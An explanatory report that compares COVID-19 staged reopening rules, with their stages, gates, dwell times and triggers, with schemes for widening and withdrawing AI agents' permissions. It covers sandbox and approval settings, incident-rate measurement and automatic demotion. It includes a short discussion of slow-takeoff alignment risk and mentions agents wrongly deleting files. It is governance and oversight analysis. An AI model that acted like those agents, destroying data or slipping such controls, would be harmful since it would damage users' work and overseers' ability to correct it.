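# Widening AI agents' permissions in stages and withdrawing them after harm, compared with COVID-19 reopening plans

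## Reopening plans, AI agents and the question of whether one can guide the other

A staged reopening plan is a rule for lifting restrictions when nobody knows in advance how far it is safe to go. Officials loosen one step, wait, look at the results, and then advance, hold or go back. Many governments followed such rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. An AI agent is, roughly, an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. Companies now widen what agents may do in a similar way, and in 2026 leading AI labs withdrew some agents' access after incidents. Whether the people who run agents can borrow from the reopening rule depends on what the rule contains and how a software mistake differs from an infection.

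### The rule and its four parts

California's reopening plan is a convenient example because its rules were explicit and fairly short. The California Department of Public Health (CDPH) introduced the *Blueprint for a Safer Economy* on August 30, 2020. It sorted every county into one of four coloured tiers: purple for widespread transmission, red for substantial, orange for moderate and yellow for minimal. A county's tier determined which businesses and activities could open. Each tier was a **stage**, one level in a planned sequence of progressively looser restrictions.

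A **gate** was the set of criteria a county had to meet before moving to the next stage. CDPH looked mainly at the rate of new cases and at test positivity, the share of coronavirus tests that came back positive. Both normally had to fit the looser tier for two weeks in a row. Larger counties also had to meet a health equity measure of gaps in transmission between communities.

A county that passed the gate also needed to have spent at least three weeks in its current tier before it could advance. This minimum stay is the **dwell time**. CDPH wanted to see the full effect of each change before making another. For the same reason, a county could move forward only one tier at a time, however good its numbers were.

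The last part is the **trigger**, the observed result that leads officials to reimpose restrictions. If a county's figures fell within a stricter tier for two weekly assessments in a row, the state reviewed the latest ten days of data, including hospital admissions. A county with objective signs of stability or improvement could stay in its current tier. Otherwise it had to return to a stricter one, a step called **re-tightening** in this report, and normally had three days to carry out the closures.

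The reopening plan was slower to loosen restrictions than to tighten them. In the autumn of 2020, purple meant more than 7 new cases a day per 100,000 people. If a purple county's rate dropped to 5 and its test positivity was low enough for red, it could enter red only after the figures had held for a second week and it had spent at least three weeks in purple. Even a drop to 1 would have moved it only to red. Officials could move a county back at any time, and by more than one tier.

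The trigger was based on cases and test positivity, with hospital data as a check. It did not depend on deaths, which come weeks after infection. Anyone who wants to copy the rule for agents also has to choose what to count and how early in the chain of events to count it.

### What an agent may do, and who has to approve it

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a governance framework from ExxonMobil, defines an AI agent as a wholly or partly autonomous computer system that perceives its environment, reasons, plans and acts to achieve goals. Current products are usually built around a language model, which acts through software tools that let it fetch a web page, run a command or edit a document.

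A **permission** is an action the operator technically allows an agent to take, such as reading a file, sending a message, spending money or reaching the internet. **Autonomy** is how far the agent may act without a person approving each step. They are separate settings, though people often conflate them because a trusted agent tends to get more of both.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for access and oversight. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox mode, which limits what Codex can technically do, and an approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. One user can confine Codex to reading files and turn off every approval prompt, which gives it narrow access with no supervision. Another can let it edit files throughout a project but make it ask before running any command that is not on a list of safe ones. Codex can also run with no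 sandbox and no approvals, a mode OpenAI labels dangerous and does not recommend. The settings still interact, because a person can approve a single step outside the sandbox.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the same separation in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may do sums in the background all day without supervision, while an agent with many tools may keep stopping to ask its user for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy but less power to act (which they call "agency", and which corresponds roughly to permissions here). An agent could even have access to a company's whole network and still need a person's approval for every action.

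Capability, or what the agent can do if nobody restrains it, is different again. Zheng and colleagues compare a capable agent with an employee who could do a job alone but still needs sign-off. Capability limits how much autonomy the agent can have, and the organisation chooses a level within that limit by weighing the possible impact, whether anyone can undo the agent's actions, and who answers for the result. It can later raise or lower that level without reassessing the agent's capability. A staged rule needs this, because going back a stage is only practical if the operator can do it without rebuilding the system.

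So a stage for an agent has to specify at least two things, which actions the agent may take and which of those need a person's approval, whereas a Californian tier mostly specified only what was allowed. After a bad deletion, a company might take away the agent's permission to delete, or keep the permission and require a person to approve each deletion. Both count as re-tightening, but they have different drawbacks and fail in different ways. Requiring approval, for example, prevents bad deletions only if the person approving them pays attention.

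### Infections, incidents and exposure

Epidemiologists measure a disease's spread with the **reproduction number**, or R, the average number of people one infected person infects. Cases grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. Reopening increases contact between people, which tends to raise R, so a plan needs a way to reimpose restrictions.

Measuring agents' mistakes requires different quantities. **Exposure** is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as tasks completed or miles driven by a self-driving car. The **incident rate** is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files twice in its first 1,000 tasks and ten times in its next 10,000. The count is five times higher, but the incident rate has halved, from two per thousand tasks to one. A company that tracked only the count would withdraw permissions from an agent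 that was getting safer.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn about this problem in public databases of AI incidents in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They point out that a raw count mixes together how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. They borrow the remedy from epidemiology, which has long had to separate exposure from the rate of harm.

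CDPH faced a similar difficulty, because a county that tests more people finds more cases. It therefore adjusted larger counties' case rates for testing volume. It halved the rate of those that tested at twice the state median or more, partly to avoid punishing counties for testing more. Operators of agents face the same temptation to punish careful teams, because a team that searches its logs carefully will report more incidents than one that does not.

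**Detection lag** is the time between a harmful event and its discovery by someone who can act on it. CDPH built a seven-day lag into its case rate because reports came in late. Someone might notice a missing database within minutes, or only when looking for an old record. A **near miss** is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an attempted deletion that the sandbox blocked.

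The main difference between the two cases is that an infection causes further infections. If R is above 1, a county that ignores ten new cases may soon have twenty, even if it loosens no more restrictions. Wrongly deleting a database may destroy a great deal of work, but it is usually an **independent harm**, in which one event does not make the next more likely. The number of deletions next week depends on how many tasks agents carry out and how often they go wrong, not on how many deletions happened last week.

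An independent event can still be evidence. If an agent deletes a database because of a flaw in its underlying model, other agents built on that model may have the flaw too. The deletion should then raise everyone's estimate of the danger, even though it has not raised the danger itself. With a virus, a new case does both at once. (Some failures of agents do spread from one system to another, and for those the epidemic comparison is much closer.)

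The difference affects how much harm waiting does. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, use pandemic responses to argue that regulators should sometimes act on AI before the evidence is complete. They write that where harm spreads quickly, the harm from delay is often multiplicative, while the burden of early action is often linear. The argument is good where harm does spread quickly, and they themselves tie it to how interconnected the systems are. When a single agent works on a single company's files, waiting another week adds roughly another week's worth of mistakes. The case for withdrawing its permissions early has to rest on something else, most obviously how bad one mistake could be.

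### Earlier comparisons of COVID-19 with AI

People have compared the pandemic with AI before, mostly to ask whether societies heed warnings. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna considered a "slow takeoff", in which advanced AI arrives gradually. She used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A gradual arrival should let institutions learn from experience with weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that there is a serious problem.

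Krakovna argued that COVID-19 offered all of these chances and that most institutions wasted them. Governments had lived through SARS but failed to apply its lessons to a virus that behaved differently and could spread from people without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the epidemic spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. People were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020. She concluded that without more competent institutions, slow takeoff might not be much safer than fast takeoff.

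The replies disputed the comparison. One commenter, who had reviewed the post for a newsletter on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), expected the underlying causes of misalignment to stay much the same as systems grew stronger. COVID-19, by contrast, had created new problems, for instance in supply chains. He later conceded that governments had also failed at problems they already knew about, which weakened his point. He also thought the timing differed, because most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for the virus, whereas a slow takeoff would give them years to respond.

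His remaining objection matters most for permission rules. He wrote that the hope in alignment is to learn from failures of weaker systems and so prevent failures in powerful ones. He would be pessimistic about any plan that relied on noticing a powerful system's failure and then mobilising institutions quickly. A trigger also relies on noticing a failure and then responding, so the objection applies to it, at least where the first failure could be very large. The objection is weaker for everyday mistakes, because a coding agent's network access can be switched off by changing its settings, without any government's agreement.

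Another commenter thought the pandemic looked more like *fast* takeoff. The virus appeared suddenly, and it took months of careful data analysis to establish that it was worse than seasonal flu, whereas the effects of gradually improving AI would be as obvious as those of cars. Someone else answered that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had given plenty of warning. Krakovna replied that the response during 2020 better matched a takeoff lasting months, while the lack of preparation before 2020 better matched a slow one, and said she was not very confident in the analogy. After the Omicron variant appeared, a commenter who was apparently Krakovna still generally endorsed the analogy. The commenter added that Britain had delayed a lockdown during the Alpha wave for political reasons, but that governments generally moved faster against Omicron, a hint that institutions improve with practice.

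The comparison reappeared in 2026 in more popular writing. In *Something big is happening in AI*, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer (2026) likened the moment to February 2020, when few people saw what was coming, and urged readers to start using AI seriously and put their finances in order. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing...*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) replied that AI is not an epidemic to wait out, and that the panicked behaviour of the COVID-19 years was poorly calibrated even for a pandemic. The writers disagreed about how frightened people should be, and neither essay contains a rule for restricting an agent.

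*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applies disease surveillance methods to AI incidents, separating a steady background level from sudden surges and correcting for late reports. Its data come from incidents that reached the media, so it can describe patterns of reporting but not true incident rates. In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) note that Chinese authorities now group AI incidents with epidemics as possible sources of catastrophe, and propose fitting developers' safety policies into China's emergency system. The thresholds in those policies are based on dangerous capabilities, so a developer would add safeguards because of what a model can do, without waiting for it to cause harm.

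None of these works proposes the reopening rule for agents' permissions. The nearest designs come from software engineering. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation before an agent gains autonomy at a skill, and withdraws that autonomy automatically when quality drops. *Soei* (2026) sets evidence gates for coding agents and demotes them automatically when their measured results worsen. Both have stages, gates and triggers, and *The Digital Apprentice* relates its stages to earlier classifications of autonomy. A limited search of preprints, news and the wider web found no proposal to model agents' permissions on a COVID-19 reopening plan. One may exist, but for now the comparison is an inference across separate literatures, and critics have not yet had a detailed version to assess.

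## How reopening rules worked and how governments applied them

A reopening rule is a feedback loop with a long delay. Officials loosen restrictions, people meet more often, and if that pushes R above 1, infections grow. Some people become ill enough to go to hospital about ten days after infection, and deaths follow at about three weeks. When admissions or deaths reach the trigger, officials bring the restrictions back, people meet less, R falls below 1 and infections shrink. Unlike an agent's independent mistakes, infections keep multiplying during the delay, so the rule's designers have to find a way to act before admissions and deaths reach their worst levels.

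### What a delay costs

While R is steady and few people are immune, infections grow exponentially. If an area starts with I₀ new infections a day and the number doubles every d days, then after t days it is

I(t) = I₀ × 2^(t/d)

When infections are shrinking, the same formula works with a minus sign in front of t and the halving time in place of d.

In an illustrative area with 100 new infections a day, officials loosen the rules and infections start doubling every 5 days. People who die do so 21 days after infection. By the time the first deaths from the loosening appear, infections have doubled 21/5 = 4.2 times, which is about an 18-fold increase, to 1,800 a day. Officials tighten the rules at once, and infections start halving every 10 days. Returning to 100 a day takes 4.2 halvings, or 42 days, twice as long as the rise.

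Deaths would be even more misleading. On the day officials tighten restrictions, deaths still reflect infections from three weeks earlier, so they keep rising for another three weeks, to about 18 times their starting level, even though the restrictions worked from the first day. Someone who watched only deaths might well conclude that the restrictions had failed.

The example is simplified, but its numbers are plausible. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) used a 5-day doubling time for the early arrival of infections in Britain. The 10-day halving time is, if anything, optimistic. *Trends in SARS-CoV-2 infection prevalence during England's roadmap out of lockdown* (Eales, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimated that R was 0.76 during England's lockdown of early 2021. Under that paper's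 formula for converting growth rates into R, this implies a halving time of about 17 days, so the return to 100 infections a day would take more than ten weeks.

### Choosing what to count

An earlier signal shortens the whole episode. The table repeats the calculation for three signals, with round numbers for the delays.

| Signal that leads officials to tighten | Delay after infection | Daily infections by then, starting from 100 | Time needed to get back to 100 | Total infections over the episode |
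|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | 10 days | 400 | 20 days | about 6,500 |
| Intensive-care admissions | 14 days | about 700 | 28 days | about 12,900 |
| Deaths | 21 days | about 1,800 | 42 days | about 37,600 |

An extra eleven days of delay produces nearly six times as many infections. Officials could in principle offset the delay by setting a very low threshold for deaths, but then they would be reacting to tiny numbers. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that 4.4% of infected people in Britain would need hospital treatment and 0.9% would die. At 100 infections a day, that is four or five admissions but, on average, less than one death, so three deaths in a day could be the start of a new wave or just chance.

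Confirmed cases give an even earlier signal, but they depend on how much testing is done, which is why California adjusted its case rates. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, argued that rises and falls in confirmed cases may have reflected changes in testing more than in the epidemic. They chose hospital admissions as the clearest early signal. Ferguson and colleagues used new intensive-care cases because hospitals tested the sickest patients most completely.

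Several plans used intensive-care occupancy, the number of beds in use, as a trigger because governments most wanted to keep it within limits. Occupancy lags behind admissions because patients accumulate over days, and it depends on how long patients stay as well as how many arrive.

### Separate thresholds for closing and reopening

Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published Report 9 on March 16, 2020, a week before the UK's first lockdown. They simulated individual people in households, schools and workplaces. They projected about 510,000 deaths in Britain if there were no controls and people did not change their behaviour, a scenario they considered unlikely. Even a slowed epidemic would have overwhelmed hospitals, so they recommended pushing R below 1 until a vaccine was available, possibly 18 months or more later. Because restrictions might have to last that long, they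 also tested a policy of switching them on and off.

Under this policy, population-wide distancing and school and university closures began when hospitals diagnosed more than a set number of new intensive-care cases in a week, such as 100. These measures ended when the weekly count fell below a lower number, such as 50. People with symptoms isolated at home throughout, and their households quarantined.

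The gap helps keep schools from repeatedly opening and shutting. If ministers both closed and reopened schools at 100 cases, chance fluctuations around that number could reverse the decision from week to week. Each reopening would also begin with infections already high. In the earlier example, cases take 5 days to grow from 50 back to 100, and 10 days from 25. A thermostat has a similar gap between its "on" and "off" temperatures, so that the heating does not keep switching.

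In the simulations, waiting for a lower weekly case count before reopening led to fewer deaths. One scenario assumed that R would be 2.4 in a population with no immunity, and that ministers used every measure and closed at 100 cases a week. Reopening at 75 cases a week led to about 16,000 deaths over two years, compared with about 13,000 when reopening at 25. The lower threshold made each closure longer but did not change the share of the two years spent under distancing, presumably because closures came less often.

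The threshold for closing mattered more. In Ferguson and colleagues' model, raising it from 100 cases a week to 400, with reopening always set at a quarter of the closing figure, tripled deaths from 13,000 to 39,000. Peak demand for intensive-care beds rose from 1,800 to 4,900, just within Britain's capacity of roughly 5,000. The higher threshold reduced the time under distancing only from 77% to 71%.

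Not every plan had separate thresholds for closing and reopening. California's tiers, described earlier, relied on waiting periods to prevent rapid switching, and the Warwick and Austin models used the same figure for both.

### Warwick's two ways out of lockdown

In *Predictions of COVID-19 dynamics in the UK*, Keeling, Hill and colleagues (2021) modelled a lockdown that switched on and off region by region. Their model lifted all restrictions on May 7, 2020. Each of ten UK regions then went back into lockdown whenever its intensive-care occupancy rose above 45 patients per million people, equivalent to 3,000 beds across the country, and came out when occupancy fell below that level. Although the same threshold triggered both changes, the regions switched only a few times because occupancy responded so slowly to restrictions.

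This protected the hospitals. The epidemic continued into the second half of 2021 as a series of ever smaller regional waves. In the model, about 155,000 people still died, compared with about 201,000 with no controls, and the average person spent 242 days in lockdown. Deaths remained high because a trigger based on hospital capacity lets people become infected as long as there are beds for them, and the model included no vaccine. Keeling said in the University of Warwick's *The need for a measured approach for relaxation of lockdown measures* that minimising deaths would require long-term distancing until a vaccine arrived.

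In *Simulations of Potential Exit Strategies*, the same group (Keeling, Tildesley and colleagues, 2020) also modelled a reopening in which contacts increased in four phases, beginning on May 11, June 1, July 1 and August 15. Workplace contacts rose by 20% in the first phase and by 50% in the last, by which time leisure contacts were up 75%. All children returned to school in September.

In the simulations, infections kept falling through the first two phases. In the third, they rose unless contact tracers found and isolated each case's contacts. Without tracing, the fourth phase brought a second wave about as large as the first, and even with tracing, about a quarter of the simulations produced a wave with more than 1,000 deaths.

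This plan had stages but no gates or triggers. Its dates were fixed, so the model moved to the fourth phase even when the third had gone badly. The model's good results depended on tracers reaching 80% of contacts and on people still obeying the remaining rules, and the team called both assumptions largely suppositions. They urged officials to watch the data closely and act promptly if infections grew. Stages spread the risk over time, but they make people safer only if someone checks the results and is willing to stop reopening.

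### Austin's staged alerts

The Austin model began with two settings, lockdown and relaxed. In *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) looked for the shortest total time in lockdown that would keep the city's hospitals within capacity. Under the policy they found, the city would lock down when the seven-day average of daily admissions passed 80, or 215 after September 2020. It would reopen when admissions were below the same threshold and, as a safeguard, hospitals were less than 60% full.

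They expected this policy to need about 135 days of lockdown. An arbitrary threshold of 50 admissions a day would also have protected the hospitals, but with more than 150 extra days of lockdown. As in Warwick's model, protecting hospitals was a different goal from preventing deaths. The optimised policy led to about 2,900 deaths, almost the same as never locking down again, although the figure for never locking down left out deaths caused by full hospitals. Staying in lockdown until September 2021 led to about 81 deaths.

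Yang and colleagues expanded the model to four stages, called blue, yellow, orange and red. They assumed that a day in one stage cost ten times as much as a day in the stage below it. They then searched by computer for the lowest-cost thresholds that kept intensive-care demand within Austin's 331 beds in at least 95% of simulations. The city would enter yellow at 10 admissions a day, orange at 20 and red, the equivalent of a stay-at-home order, at 120. It would move back down at the same thresholds, but only after at least two weeks in a stage.

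With the extra stages, the median simulation spent 14 days in red. When Yang and colleagues allowed only yellow and red, even the best threshold led to 65 days. Orange slows the virus fairly early and at much lower cost than red, so the city often avoids red or needs it only briefly. Yang and colleagues also tested two existing sets of thresholds in the model. France's set, based on the share of intensive-care beds occupied by COVID-19 patients, had a 38% chance of letting demand exceed capacity because it tightened restrictions too late. Under a Harvard set based on new cases, demand never exceeded capacity, but the median time in red was 42 days.

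The comparison somewhat favours the Austin design, because Yang and colleagues tested their thresholds on new simulations from the same model that had produced the thresholds, with Austin's own hospital capacity. The advantage of intermediate stages is easier to generalise than the exact numbers.

### Gradual release against on-off cycles

Rawson, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *How and When to End the COVID-19 Lockdown*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They compared releasing the UK population in groups with releasing everyone at once and locking down again when infections climbed too high. For each strategy, they looked for the timing that released people as early as possible while keeping the number infected at any time below about 4 million, their estimate of what the health service could handle.

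The best gradual plan released roughly half the people in lockdown two to four weeks after the first peak and the rest three or four months later, after a second peak. The best on-off plan let everyone out for only one or two weeks at a time, which left officials very little time to notice a rise and respond. Rawson and colleagues therefore judged the worst case under gradual release more manageable and warned against reopening by an on-off threshold.

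In this model, "gradual" means that more people leave lockdown at each step, whereas in Austin everyone moved to slightly looser rules. The model was also simple, ignoring age and assuming that recovery gave permanent immunity. Its standard runs used a higher transmission rate for gradual release than for on-off release. The model supports a fairly modest claim, that a smaller step gives officials more time to react if they have misjudged the risk.

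### England in 2020

On April 16, 2020, the UK government set five tests for easing England's first lockdown, covering hospital capacity, protective equipment, falling deaths, falling infection rates and the risk of a second peak. *Lifting lockdown in 2021* (Haddon, Sasse and Tetlow, 2021), a paper from the think tank the Institute for Government, found that the government never adequately explained how it would assess the tests or reconcile them with its other aims. Ministers were also worried about jobs, education and mental health, which the tests did not cover. Even the government's scientific advisers were unsure of its priorities.

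Schools began to reopen on June 1, non-essential shops on June 15, and pubs, restaurants and hairdressers on July 4. Ferguson and colleagues had estimated that a change in restrictions takes two to three weeks to show up in hospital figures, so the 19 days between the last two steps left almost no time to see the effect of reopening shops.

The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of the four UK governments had a plan for leaving lockdown when they entered it, according to Hello Rayo's news article *Response from all four UK governments was 'too little, too late'*. The article also reports that experts had warned ministers that the July 4 easing was highly risky. According to the inquiry, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland reduced their chance of needing another lockdown by easing more gradually that summer.

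The government also improvised when it tightened restrictions again. Leicester went into the first local lockdown on the day England's pubs reopened. In August the government subsidised restaurant meals to help the hospitality industry, without consulting its leading epidemiologists. It then banned gatherings of more than six people on September 14, announced a 10 p.m. curfew for pubs and restaurants on September 22, and introduced three tiers of local restrictions on October 14. A second national lockdown began on November 5, more than seven weeks after the ban on larger gatherings.

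That lockdown ended on December 2. Ministers promised looser rules for Christmas, then tightened them on December 19, and England was in a third lockdown by early January. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* called the response of all four governments repeatedly "too little, too late". It also concluded that the lockdowns saved lives, but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. Because England hardly had a reopening rule in 2020, the events of that year are weak evidence about whether such rules work.

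### American states and Germany's emergency brake

On April 16, 2020, the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published *Opening Up America Again*, a plan for reopening in three phases. Before each phase, a state was supposed to see 14 days of decline in either cases or the share of tests that were positive, along with falling reports of symptoms and hospitals that could cope. These criteria were only advice, and state governors decided when to reopen. In early May, a New York Times analysis found that most of the states then reopening did not meet the criteria.

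Duque and colleagues recount how Texas began its first phase of reopening on May 1 and forced Austin to relax several of its own requirements. Austin had a better model of its own epidemic than the state did, but it could not opt out because the state had the authority to decide. A surge followed in early summer, and Texas closed its bars again on June 26.

Austin's alert system had a clearer test that winter. In October 2020 the local hospitals cut their estimate of the intensive-care beds available for COVID-19 from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Yang and colleagues recalculated and lowered the thresholds for the orange and red alert levels. To avoid undermining public trust, the city did not announce the new thresholds until admissions began to rise. It moved to red on December 23, and intensive-care use peaked just under 200 beds on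 January 12.

By March 2021 the county that includes Austin had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole. The Austin area had also spent fewer days under state-ordered restrictions that winter than any other hospital region in Texas. The alert system's thresholds probably helped, but the gap in deaths doesn't measure how much, because cities also differ in age, income, housing and people's willingness to cooperate, and there is no way to observe how Austin would have fared without the system.

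Germany came closest to an automatic trigger with its "emergency brake". In March 2021 the federal and state governments agreed to undo recent reopenings wherever weekly cases passed 100 per 100,000 people. Several states applied the agreement loosely or not at all, so in April parliament wrote a brake into federal law. After three consecutive days above 100, a district had to impose a night-time curfew, limits on private meetings and a range of closures. Schools switched to remote teaching above 165. A district could lift the measures only after five consecutive working days below 100, a longer period than the three days that triggered them.

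The law largely removed the states' discretion over when to tighten restrictions. Its effect on the epidemic is harder to establish because national case rates peaked within days of the law taking effect, when most people testing positive had caught the virus before the law began. Cases then fell through May and June, but vaccination sped up and the weather improved over the same period.

### England's 2021 roadmap

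England's plan for leaving its third lockdown was much more careful than its plan for leaving the first. The UK government's *COVID-19 Response* (2021) set out four steps, to be guided by "data, not dates". At least five weeks had to pass between steps, four for the effects to appear in the data and for scientists to analyse them, and one to give people notice of the next change.

*Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England* lists the four tests that each step had to pass. The vaccination programme had to be going well, the vaccines had to be keeping people out of hospital, the health service could not be at risk of being overwhelmed, and no new variant could have changed the assessment of the risks. None of the tests contained a number. The roadmap set a minimum time at each step, but it made little provision for tightening restrictions again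 and had no preset trigger for doing so. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, described it as "cautious but irreversible".

The government mostly followed the plan. Schools reopened on March 8, and outdoor meetings of up to six people became legal on March 29 as the second half of Step 1. Shops and outdoor hospitality opened on April 12, and indoor hospitality on May 17. Step 4, which would remove the remaining legal limits on social contact, was due on June 21. By then the Delta variant was spreading and cases were rising, so the government delayed the step until July 19.

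Eales and colleagues estimated that infections in England rose about eightfold before Step 4, from 0.09% of people in mid-May to 0.74% on July 12. Under a rule based on infections, the restrictions would have stayed, but the four tests were about hospital pressure and vaccines. By July 19, about 68% of adults had received two doses and 87.5% at least one. Each infection was now much less likely to put someone in hospital, so the government could accept more infections.

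### Separating the roadmap's effect from everything else

Eales and colleagues had unusually good data on the effect of each step because they tested random samples of between about 98,000 and 168,000 people in each round, whether or not those people felt ill. They estimated that R changed about 8 days after the restrictions did. R was 0.76 during the lockdown and rose to 1.39 after schools reopened.

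After the next loosening, which let more people meet outdoors, R fell to 0.39. The new rules are very unlikely to have caused the fall. The change coincided with the Easter holidays, when schools and some workplaces closed, and the holidays had a much larger effect than the rules. R then rose to 1.07 after shops opened and to 1.28 after indoor hospitality opened.

By Step 3, vaccination was pushing R down and Delta was pushing it up. Before adjusting for these effects, Eales and colleagues estimated that R after Step 3 was 1.20 times its previous level. The adjusted estimate was 1.49, with a range from 1.02, which is almost no effect, to 1.75. Even with very large random samples, they could not tell precisely how much the step had changed R.

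People's behaviour did not closely follow the rules. In *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022) reviewed the Warwick projections that had informed each step and found that people became more careful quickly when restrictions began but relaxed only slowly when they ended. The European football championship increased mixing in June and early July. The number of people receiving phone alerts to isolate then surged, and infections dropped sharply in late July, just after the last legal limits on contact ended.

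Hospital admissions generally stayed within the projections' 95% ranges until September 2021, but the ranges were wide and some of the errors cancelled out. The early May projections, for example, assumed that people would mix more than they did, which should have made them too high. But they also left out Delta, which Keeling and colleagues later estimated to be 67% more transmissible than the previous variant, and admissions were higher than the central projection.

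The four-week delay to Step 4 is the decision most likely to have changed the outcome. *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants* estimated in June 2021 that going ahead on time would cause a large third wave of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and that waiting a month would substantially reduce it. The delay probably helped, but less than expected at the time. The Warwick projections from the same month overestimated admissions because their standard assumptions about vaccines were too pessimistic. Vaccines that worked better than assumed would have made the wave smaller with or without the delay.

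The government also had to decide before the evidence from Step 3 was clear. Keeling and colleagues produced their projections on June 8, three weeks after Step 3, and could not yet tell how much the step had changed people's behaviour. Their work went through two expert committees before it reached ministers. For each step, nearly a week passed between the last data and the public announcement, and the change took effect a week later.

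## How agents gain and lose permissions in stages

England's roadmap usually moved the whole country from one step to the next on a single day. A company that runs an AI agent can make much smaller changes, because many separate settings control what the agent may do. The company can loosen one setting for one kind of task and leave the rest unchanged.

### What a company can loosen

The most basic settings control which tools an agent can use and whether it can change things with them or only read. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a design in which every new agent starts with two visible tools and may only read and list. Network access can also be partial. OpenAI (2026) lets the coding agents it uses internally contact a list of expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

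A spending limit caps the loss from a mistake, even one nobody predicted. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose market suddenly becomes volatile. Its owner could lower the agent's position limits, require a person to approve its trades, or only let it recommend trades. The market no longer resembles the one in which people tested the agent, even though the agent itself has not changed.

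Users can oversee an agent in more ways than by requiring or waiving approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator makes the plan and calls on the agent for help, a consultant comments while the agent plans and does most of the work, and an observer can do little except switch the agent off.

Removing approval prompts also lets an agent work unsupervised for longer, even if nobody intended that. An agent that stops every few minutes to ask permission can't work through the night. Longer unsupervised runs can increase the detection lag, since an agent that misreads an instruction at midnight may repeat the error until someone checks its work in the morning.

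The last thing to loosen is the number of people or systems that a mistake could reach. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which software replaces most approval prompts. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company first offered the mode as a research preview to customers on its Team plan, with business customers on other plans to follow within days. The agent had the same new freedom for every user in the preview, but a serious flaw would have reached fewer people than in a wider release.

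### Why one level of trust is too coarse

Suppose one agent can read every file in a company but cannot send anything outside it, while another can email customers but can open only one folder. Shajari counts one set of permissions as no wider than another only if it allows no more in every respect, so this pair, like many others, cannot be ranked. Moving an agent from one set to the other would tighten some permissions and loosen others. A California county always knew which reopening tier was stricter, but an instruction to put an agent "back one stage" may be unclear unless someone has put the stages in order beforehand.

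Tasks also differ in how much a mistake matters. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that an agent's authority should depend on how critical the task is, how easily someone can check the result, and whether it can be undone. For example, an agent could be equally good at drafting and sending emails and still deserve more freedom with drafting, because sending an email is irreversible.

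A single score can also hide a dangerous weakness. AWS rates each agent from 0 to 100, with weights of 25% for accuracy, 20% each for safety, consistency and compliance, and 15% for efficiency. An agent that scored 0 for safety and 100 on everything else would average 80, enough for the second-highest tier, "trusted". AWS prevents this by setting a separate minimum for safety.

Other designs avoid the problem by assigning permissions skill by skill, or by sorting individual actions by risk, but each record then covers fewer tasks. An agent that completes 1,000 tasks spread evenly over 20 skills has a record of only 50 tasks in each. It is also statistically hard to determine how many incident-free tasks should earn a promotion.

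### The promotion rule in *The Digital Apprentice*

*The Digital Apprentice*, which Travis Weber and Rohit Taneja of the company Pheo published in June 2026, contains an unusually explicit rule for moving an agent between stages. The agent learns from one professional and has a separate tier for each skill, so it might summarise reports on its own while still needing approval for every piece of advice.

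| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe only | Watch people work and form hypotheses, with no output | Guides the agent |
| L0, sandbox | Write drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft |
| L1, draft | Produce outputs that take effect once approved | Approves each output before it takes effect |
| L2, autonomous | Carry out the skill alone, under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

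A skill moves from Pre-L0 to L0 once a person authorises it after a set number of observed sessions. Every later promotion depends mainly on how often people have to correct the agent. Weber and Taneja divide its outputs into consecutive windows of equal size. For each window W, the correction rate is

ρ(W) = outputs in W that needed a person's correction ÷ all outputs in W

For the latest window, Wₜ, the skill moves up a tier only if all of these conditions hold:

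- **Improvement:** ρ(Wₜ) is lower than ρ(Wₜ₋₃), the rate three windows earlier.
- **Few remaining corrections:** ρ(Wₜ) is no higher than a chosen limit.
- **Quality:** if a validated automatic scorer is available, a large enough share of the outputs reaches a minimum score.
- **Authorisation:** a person explicitly approves the promotion, and the system records it.

The system demotes the skill automatically, without approval, if the correction rate exceeds a separate limit or if the agent's requests become too unlike those it has handled before. To regain the tier, the skill has to meet every condition again and get a new authorisation.

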